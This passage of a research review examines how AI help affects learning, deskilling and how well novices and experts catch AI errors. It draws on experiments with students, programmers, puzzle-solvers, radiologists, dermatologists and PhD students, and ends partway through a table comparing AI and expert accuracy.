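A larger study shows that differences between people matter. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading questions from SAT practice material. About half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, the researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers removed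 the AI without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem.

| Experiment | Solved without AI: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could solve three by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

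In that second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%, so the results resemble those of the programmers. But 37 people who had access to the AI reported not using it, and they solved 89%. Avoiding AI can't explain why they beat the control group by 12 points, because the control group had no AI either. More likely, people who choose not to use a chatbot are better at fractions or more determined than average, even though a pretest of three easy problems found no significant difference. If so, some of the gap between those who wanted answers and those who wanted hints probably also comes from differences in skill or determination.

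These adults had learned fractions long ago, so the experiments are better evidence about practice and effort than about how people learn new skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Irritation at losing the tool could have the same effect. Participants also had little financial reason to keep trying, because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

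### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

Researchers have to assign the kind of help at random to separate its effect from that of the person receiving it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment that did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, which made up about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

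Each class practised under one of three conditions. Some had only their books and notes. Some also had "GPT Base", which was GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. Others had "GPT Tutor", the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. For GPT Tutor, teachers had also written out the correct solution to every problem and common student mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
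|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The figures for the two chatbots are the average without AI plus the researchers' estimated effects. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. This 17% is a relative change, a loss of 5.4 points from a low starting level, whereas the programmers' 17 was in percentage points. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students who had only their books, but did no better than them in the exam.

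Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what the students had learned, and so were the students' own impressions. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done better in the exam. A student or manager who judges an AI tool by the work people produce with it could easily miss the loss in learning.

GPT-4 was also bad at these problems, answering correctly only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The researchers estimate that GPT Base students scored about 36 points higher than students without AI on problems that GPT-4 always solved, but about 9 points lower on problems where it always made an error of logic. Both groups had the same books and had just heard the same teacher, so some GPT Base students must have handed in wrong answers to problems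 they would otherwise have solved.

The students also missed arithmetic mistakes about as often as errors of logic. High-school students can generally check arithmetic, so Bastani and colleagues conclude that they were just copying. This complicates the premise that people miss errors because they lack knowledge, since these students knew enough to find some of the errors they missed.

GPT Base could have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods, or by letting them copy answers and learn nothing. The researchers favour the second explanation because they found no sign that the chatbot's logical errors carried over to the matching exam problems. Their estimates also point to copying, since the estimated exam loss was still 3.5 points where the chatbot had always been right during practice, compared with 5.4 overall. But the 3.5-point loss could be due to chance, so wrong methods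 may have played a larger part than the researchers think. If copying is the main cause, a more accurate model would not solve the problem.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its use of teachers' solutions, so the experiment can't show which of them protected the students. GPT Tutor also depended on teachers who knew the subject and had worked through every problem in advance.

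### Trials in which AI help raised scores

GPT Tutor prevented a loss without producing a gain, but other researchers have found gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study with 274 participants, compares help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, and no help across four areas of mathematics. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% without help. The human tutors' hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a good result for ChatGPT, though it doesn't show that the two kinds of help are equivalent, despite the paper's title. It also suggests that people can learn from an AI-written solution when they study it as an explanation. As noted in the paper, the method is limited to subjects in which the model usually gets the answers right.

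*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a preregistered randomized trial of a tutoring system of that name with 54 participants. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a chatbot that acted as a teacher, and the third used AI Cosmos, which adds a workbench where learners write, run and debug their own code. Neither the teacher chatbot nor AI Cosmos gave complete solutions. Afterwards, participants had to solve a new problem on the same concept by themselves. The AI Cosmos group improved most, among both participants who had started with lower scores and those who had started with higher ones.

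The developers tested their own system on small groups, and everyone in the trial used AI. The trial can therefore show that one kind of AI help teaches more than another, but not that AI Cosmos teaches more than a textbook. The ChatGPT study has a group that got no help, though it is easy to do better than no help at all. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that using AI in itself prevents learning.

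### Doctors who already had the skill

The programmers and students were still learning. There is much less evidence on deskilling, the loss of skills people already have. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for studies of AI in diagnosis and found only one that measured deskilling directly.

The study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), comes from four Polish centres that do colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that detects these growths during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations that doctors did without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.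 Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is probably not due to chance alone.

However, nobody assigned patients or doctors to the two periods at random. Sánchez notes that the season, a general trend or a change in the patients could also explain the fall. If the patients who had an ordinary examination after the AI arrived were less likely to have adenomas, the rate would drop even if the doctors were as good as ever. The link with AI remained after the researchers made statistical adjustments, but they could adjust only for what the hospitals had recorded. Only 19 doctors performed the examinations, so changes in a few doctors' habits could move the average. Three months of data also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered. Sánchez treats the result as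 an early signal, which seems about right.

Even if the loss is real, it has to be weighed against what the AI adds. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%. The gain with AI was roughly 9 to 14 points, compared with a loss of 6 points when it was off. On those figures, a clinic that used AI in more than 30 to 40% of its examinations would find more adenomas overall. The calculation is crude because it combines hospitals with very different starting rates, but it suggests that the loss matters mainly to patients whose doctor works without the system, for example because it is out of order.

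Experts can also make mistakes while using AI because they trust it, even when they have lost no skill. Radiologists did so when researchers gave them false suggestions.

### Longer use and newer tools

Nearly all of these studies tested people within minutes. Anthropic says it is an open question whether its quiz predicts long-term skill, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether their effects last even a few hours. The Turkish study covered most of a term, but each exam came straight after the practice. Some evidence suggests the loss can last. In a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework still performed worse later.

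Research on longer periods has to rely mostly on observation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares successive cohorts of people training for an elite skill and finds that the newer cohorts practise differently, in a way consistent with using AI. The paper notes that its tests do not establish AI as the cause. It cites Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence, so it can't count as independent confirmation of that trial. The experiments by Liu and colleagues are closer to a replication, although they used other tasks and found a smaller effect in the best-controlled comparison.

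*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a May 2026 meta-analysis of many studies of students, found that neither the length of a study nor the version of ChatGPT made a significant difference to the results. According to the paper, the likely reason the version made no significant difference is that coursework rarely needed more than the older models could do. This is weak evidence that the results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o still apply to newer chatbots.

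Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, which carry out a whole programming job and return the result, but they expect agents to teach users even less than the chat assistant in their trial did. This prediction is reasonable. Some participants may have learned something by rereading the instructions and rewriting their questions several times, and a person who hands over the whole job needs to do much less of this.

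### What separates use that teaches from use that does not

In most cases where people learned, they still had to do the part of the work that was tested later. The programmers who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. Students using GPT Tutor had to show their work before it would help, and AI Cosmos let learners run code and see it fail. Where people learned least, the AI did that part of the work and they passed along the result.

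Who writes the first version seems to matter less. The two programmers with the highest average score let the AI write the code, as the delegators did, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. Two people are very weak evidence, but the gains from ChatGPT's maths help are consistent with this. Effort alone doesn't seem to be enough. Some programmers typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer, and they scored no better.

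So the premise that people who use AI lack the knowledge to check its work holds for those who delegate the task, and much less clearly for those who use AI to understand the subject. But delegating is also what saves time. In the programming trial, the four people who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes. The three groups that learned the most took 22 to 24 minutes, about as long as people without AI. At least when the work is new to the person doing it, an employer who buys the tool for speed is therefore paying for the kind of use that teaches least.

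Better-designed tools help only if people can't easily get around them. GPT Tutor worked in a classroom where a teacher and a second member of staff made sure nobody opened another website. At home, a student who wants the answer can ask a different chatbot. Shen and Tamkin had this problem with adults. In their first pilot, on a different recruitment platform, 35% of the people supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers made the instructions stricter for the second pilot, and about 25% still did.

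## Why non-experts accept wrong answers

People usually give some warning when they are asked for help with something they don't know well. A colleague who isn't sure of the way to the station says "left, I think". In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw points out that chatbots sound confident on every subject and rarely give such warnings.

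Readers who don't know the subject can still judge how fluent, confident and detailed an answer is, but a plausible error can match a correct answer in all three. They can also consider whether the tool has been right before, but that is only evidence of how good it is on average.

### A chatbot that was secretly wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Its three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

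In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a GPT-4o chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

These percentages include the nearly half of puzzles for which participants never opened the chat. When they opened it, they accepted 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers (a false alarm rate of about 7%) and 79.8% of its wrong ones (a miss rate of about 80%).

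Some press reports give the miss rate as 80%, which is the figure from this first experiment. Others give 73%, which is probably an average over all three experiments, since weighting them by the number of puzzles gives roughly that figure. Both figures exclude puzzles on which participants didn't consult the chatbot. With those included, participants in the first experiment accepted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

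The miss rate also overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often come up with the same wrong answers on their own. If wrong advice affected only the people who opened the chat, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 / 0.528). On that assumption, about a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced a right one, and the rest replaced a mistake they would have made anyway.

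Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100. Their accuracy rose much less, from 46% to about 51%, counting both right and wrong advice. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

People can check the price of the ball without expertise by adding the two prices. These participants could have caught many of the errors they accepted, as could the Turkish students who copied arithmetic mistakes from GPT-4. A novice with a legal question may be just as reluctant to check, and also lacks the knowledge to do it.

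### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, these participants solved 32.6% of the puzzles, while those with no time limit solved 46.9%. Participants accepted 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without a deadline, so the deadline didn't make them noticeably more trusting. Under time pressure, participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

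In the third experiment, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The table includes people who never opened the chat.

| Puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

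With payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without them. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. But they were better at the puzzles in general, and wrong advice still left them 19 points worse off than working alone, compared with 12 points in the group without payment and feedback. The difference between 12 and 19 could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

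In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more (by one standard deviation, a typical difference between people) had about 3.5 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy hard thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they opened it less often, and when they did open it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

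### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who admit they don't know an answer may ask someone who does. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether AI makes people less willing to admit it. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about films, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The questions were about visual details that text on the web rarely mentions, so the AI model the researchers used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

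Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI / with AI | Money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers on request | 36% / 6% | – |
| Stored AI answers on request | 44% / 3% | – |
| The same, with confidence ratings | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
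| The same, with reminders of the money | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| AI answers shown automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. They tried more questions with AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. It also made their confidence less accurate. Their average confidence without AI was 30 out of 100, close to the 28% they got right, but with AI it rose to 76 while they got 10% right.

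A mistake cost as much as a right answer earned, so answering made sense only for someone at least 50% sure. Judging by the averages in the experiment with confidence ratings, people without AI lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and people with it lost about 38 cents. Money made participants more careful. They asked for AI advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got 17% right instead of 10%, but they still almost never declined to answer.

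Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Looking something up ought to make people less likely to say "I don't know", and when the researchers put the six questions to three leading models, the models were often right on five. The experiments show how damaging misplaced trust can be, but the participants may have had good reason to trust the tool. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

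### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become more careful after seeing a tool fail several times, using conversations instead of single answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

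Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students had read that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. After each conversation, students gave a final answer and learned the correct one. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the adviser always argued against the student's original answer.

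When the adviser had been right four times, 95% of students switched to its answer. When it had been wrong four times in a row, 61% still switched, although only about 40% would have done so by chance, given how unsure they had been. Most students had not learned to choose the other answer, even though with two options this makes an adviser that is always wrong as useful as one that is always right.

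Across all three groups, 82% of students switched when GPT-4.5 argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be chance. This is more direct evidence than the puzzle experiments that novices can't find plausible errors, because the students read whole arguments and could ask questions. However, GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade them, unlike an ordinary chatbot.

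Feedback made a large difference. Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People without feedback followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. (These rates are lower than those above, which come from questions on which the students had been unsure.) Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Money alone had only modest effects in the film experiments, so feedback may well have had a larger effect than payment.

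Outside the laboratory, such feedback is often late or missing. Someone who gets bad advice about a lease may discover the mistake only two years later, when the landlord keeps the deposit, or may never learn that the advice was to blame.

### What people report about checking

These experiments also made checking harder than usual. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues gave their students a similar instruction. In everyday life, people can look things up, and many say they do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that produces public-service advertising. Of these, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

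The researchers also asked, as an open question, whether people check AI results, and got 890 usable replies. Of these, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 13% said they always check, but only 25% described comparing the result with another source. The real share who compare sources may be higher, because some people probably didn't explain how they check. However, people often describe their habits as better than they are, and nobody watched these respondents use AI. The survey is from May 2025, when far fewer people used these tools regularly.

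About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this rule fails when the remaining errors are hard to spot. Someone following it would question a recipe that calls for two kilograms of salt, but would miss a wrong oven temperature that sounds reasonable.

Users with more technical knowledge often rely on the same rule. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognize hallucinations. Just over half of the usable comments described a general impression, such as that an answer made no sense. Some students distrusted answers that were too general, while others distrusted answers with too much detail. The other 46% of comments described some form of verification, but in about three out of ten of those, the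 student only questioned the same model again.

The problem students reported most often was invented or incorrect sources. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect this is because such errors are easy to find, and conclude that students catch obvious mistakes but miss subtle ones. That is likely, but their survey can't show it, because students can't report errors they never noticed. The researchers also cite a test by Zhou and colleagues (2025), in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44% in complex cases. This is better evidence because the testers knew the right answers, though the trainees weren't complete non-experts.

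### Whether checking teaches people to trust AI

Universities and employers commonly tell people to verify everything an AI tool produces. Michael Rowe argues in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* that this advice is self-defeating. He thinks its unstated purpose is to make students sceptical by having them catch the tool's mistakes. But as models improve, students find fewer mistakes, partly because the remaining ones are harder to see. Each check takes effort and turns up nothing, so students conclude that the tool is reliable and eventually stop checking. He compares this to what psychologists call extinction, in which a habit fades because it is no longer rewarded.

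Whether the students' growing trust is a mistake depends on how good their checks are. Suppose a student thinks a tool's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. She checks 20 answers and finds no errors. If her checks catch every error, the chance of this result is 82% at the lower rate and 12% at the higher one, so she should now consider the lower rate almost seven times as likely. If her checks catch only one error in ten, the chances are 98% and 82%, and she has learned almost nothing. Rowe is therefore right about students who check by rereading, but a student who looks up every reference and finds that they all exist has a good reason to trust the tool with references.

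The experiments give his prediction mixed support. When Jones and colleagues' adviser had been right four times and then argued for a false answer, 96% of students accepted it, although this figure comes from only 24 conversations. But students didn't need to see the adviser be right many times before they trusted it. In the first conversation, 80% of the students in that group who disagreed with the adviser ended up accepting its answer. Across their experiments, the researchers found that people mostly trusted AI from the start and lost trust when they saw it fail.

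Some respondents to the Google and Ad Council survey did stop checking in the way Rowe describes. One used to check but became "more trusting" after using AI for a long time. Others keep checking for reasons that don't depend on finding mistakes. One is responsible for the results, and another's employer requires it. Rowe's argument probably applies best to students, who lose little if they miss an error. A proper test would follow people for months while they used a tool that was rarely wrong. The experiments lasted minutes, and most of the advice in them was much less accurate.

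### When trusting the tool is reasonable

One objection is that the researchers tricked people. They used puzzles with a built-in trap or questions chosen to defeat the model, and made chatbots give wrong answers far more often than people had reason to expect. Shaw himself, in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, calls the puzzle experiments a clean demonstration and not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". He also says that using AI can improve judgment in many settings.

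His own results support the objection more than the press coverage suggests. In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. At those rates, people would be better off using a chatbot if it were right more than about 36% of the time (0.36 × 25.2 ≈ 0.64 × 14.3). Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped them on average. The models people use do much better than that on most everyday questions, so a novice who generally trusts them will usually end up with more right answers.

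People who are good at a task need a more accurate tool to benefit from it. With payment and feedback, participants solved 64% of the puzzles alone. Right advice raised their accuracy by about 17 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 19, so the chatbot would have to be right more than about 53% of the time to improve their results overall. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious.

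Chatbots also give advice as bad as that in the experiments without being told to. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish students' maths problems wrong. A user may know that a chatbot is right 95% of the time overall but not that it is right only half the time on the kind of question she is asking. The three leading models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right about the other films, but all three gave the wrong answer when asked which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user who had checked the other answers would have had good reason to believe that one too.

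## How well experts catch plausible errors

Most people in those experiments were not experts in the subjects they were asked about. Researchers have also given wrong AI answers to doctors, teachers and scientists to see how much expertise helps in catching the errors.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known test dates from 2023. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) by how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists thought was the work of a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists gave the correct grade:

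| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a hospital with a good system could go a long time without noticing which of its radiologists depended on it. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones. Their knowledge clearly helped, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

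These figures overstate the harm in ordinary practice, because real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient depended on the readings. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop in accuracy reflects how much right advice helped. The problem isn't specific to AI either. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert.

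Experts can also miss an error because an AI tool didn't flag it. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong.

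The MASAI trial in Sweden was much larger, and its results are more encouraging. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, with two readings of each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). So if AI support led radiologists to miss some cancers, it helped them find a larger number of others. Sánchez suggests, though nobody has tested this, that AI support works well here because a radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

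### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

Qazi and colleagues studied complete diagnoses with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had finished a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They worked through six invented cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put clinically serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

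About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives average scores of 73.3% with the flawed recommendations and 84.9% with the unaltered ones. The doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with the flawed set and 90.5% with the unaltered set. Reading a flawed recommendation probably did more harm than these averages suggest, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound and some doctors never looked at any.

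The course may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, everyone in the trial had taken it, so there is no way to tell how untrained doctors would have done. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. (A later trial tried a behavioural nudge on doctors with similar training.)

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

A tool that shows its sources should make errors easier to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. The researchers' system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then answers and shows the passages it used.

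Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. They got 70.8% right alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answer. Of the 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Only one doctor did worse overall. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look alone might have corrected some of the mistakes.

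What the doctors did when CORA disagreed with them depended heavily on the passages.

| Doctor's view of the passages | Own answer wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's | Own answer right, CORA wrong: kept own |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA gave a wrong answer and no passage seemed to support it, the doctors nearly always kept their own right answer. When a passage did seem to support it, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could have supported a wrong answer, though this assumes the answer key was correct and up to date. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the doctors didn't reliably notice when that was the case.

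Yet trusting the passages was reasonable. The table covers the disagreements in which either the doctor or CORA was right. Where a passage seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases, or 84%. Even where none did, it was right in 50 of 75. A doctor who considered only these odds would have switched to CORA's answer every time, and would have lost all 48 right answers that CORA disputed.

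The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't control which passages looked supportive. Doctors who knew a topic well may have recognized that the passage wasn't supportive and kept their answer, while those who were unsure may have judged it supportive and switched. In that case, some of the effect comes from how well each doctor knew the topic.

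Other ways of presenting an answer may matter as much as citations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Some saw only a diagnosis from GPT-4, some a list of five possible diagnoses, and some step-by-step reasoning. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with a bare diagnosis or with reasoning, but 80% of the time with a list. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different numbers of cases in each format, and radiologists may sometimes have reached the wrong diagnosis on their own. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

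### Teachers and researchers as checkers

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters scored each video alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and were told to "verify, don't copy". The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. In 26 cases, they judged that a rater could find the error from the video itself.

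The raters disagreed with 44% of these altered scores and missed the other 56%. They also wrongly disagreed with 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Most of the misses did little damage, because the raters had already written down their own scores and changed only about one in five after seeing an altered score.

In one unaltered case, by contrast, the AI judge caught a mistake that the human raters missed. The narrator of a biology video says that cells copy their DNA in prophase I, a stage of cell division, but they copy it before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The raters had teaching experience, but spotting this error required knowledge of cell biology.

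*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) matched experts to the material much more closely. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in their fields, asked them for research questions within those fields, and had AI research tools write long reports to answer them. The students then judged whether the scientific literature supported individual claims in the reports. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the rest and had falsified 120 of them, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The students knew there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

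The students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The totals imply that the students accepted between 28% and 47% of the false claims. When Huang and colleagues later revealed the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so they could recognize the errors once somebody pointed them out.

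In the next round, the students saw an AI fact-checker's conclusions and reasons, and decided whether to change their own verdicts. The fact-checker was right about 72.7% of the hidden claims. After seeing its verdicts, the students were right about 80.4%, better than either had done alone. They kept 19 of the 23 right answers they had given where the fact-checker was wrong, and switched to the right answer on 32 of the 40 claims where only the fact-checker had been right. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. Two more rounds with stronger fact-checkers raised the students' accuracy to 90.9%, although part of that gain may come from returning to the same claims several times.

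These students resisted wrong advice 83% of the time, compared with 65% overall for the dermatologists. One likely reason is that the students could search the literature and spend hours on a hard claim. The dermatologists had 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

### When a review improves the result

Catching errors isn't enough to make a review worthwhile, because reviewers also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Let *d* be the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and *c* the share of those that she then puts right. Finally, let *f* be the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. After the review, the share of right answers is

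a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dc

The first term represents the right answers that survive the review, and the second represents the errors that the reviewer repairs. The table uses invented figures for two reviewers.

| Reviewer | d | c | f | Result if the AI is 90% right | Result if the AI is 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Expert | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 92.7% | 96.6% |

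When the model is 90% accurate, the expert improves the results and the novice makes them worse. When it is 99% accurate, even the expert makes them worse. In 1,000 answers, she fixes about 5 of the 10 errors but changes about 30 correct answers to wrong ones, so the number of errors rises from 10 to about 34.

A review raises accuracy only when *a* is below dc/(dc + f), which is about 95% for this expert and 67% for this novice. To improve on the 99% accurate model, the expert would have to spoil fewer than about 1 in 180 right answers. An expert who knew how good the model was would probably overrule it less often, but she might also catch fewer of its errors.

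The dermatology and research-report studies give enough detail to calculate the same quantities from real decisions.

| | Dermatologists | PhD students, first round with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy alone | 87.5% | 72.7% |
| Experts' accuracy alone | 70.8% | 60.8% |
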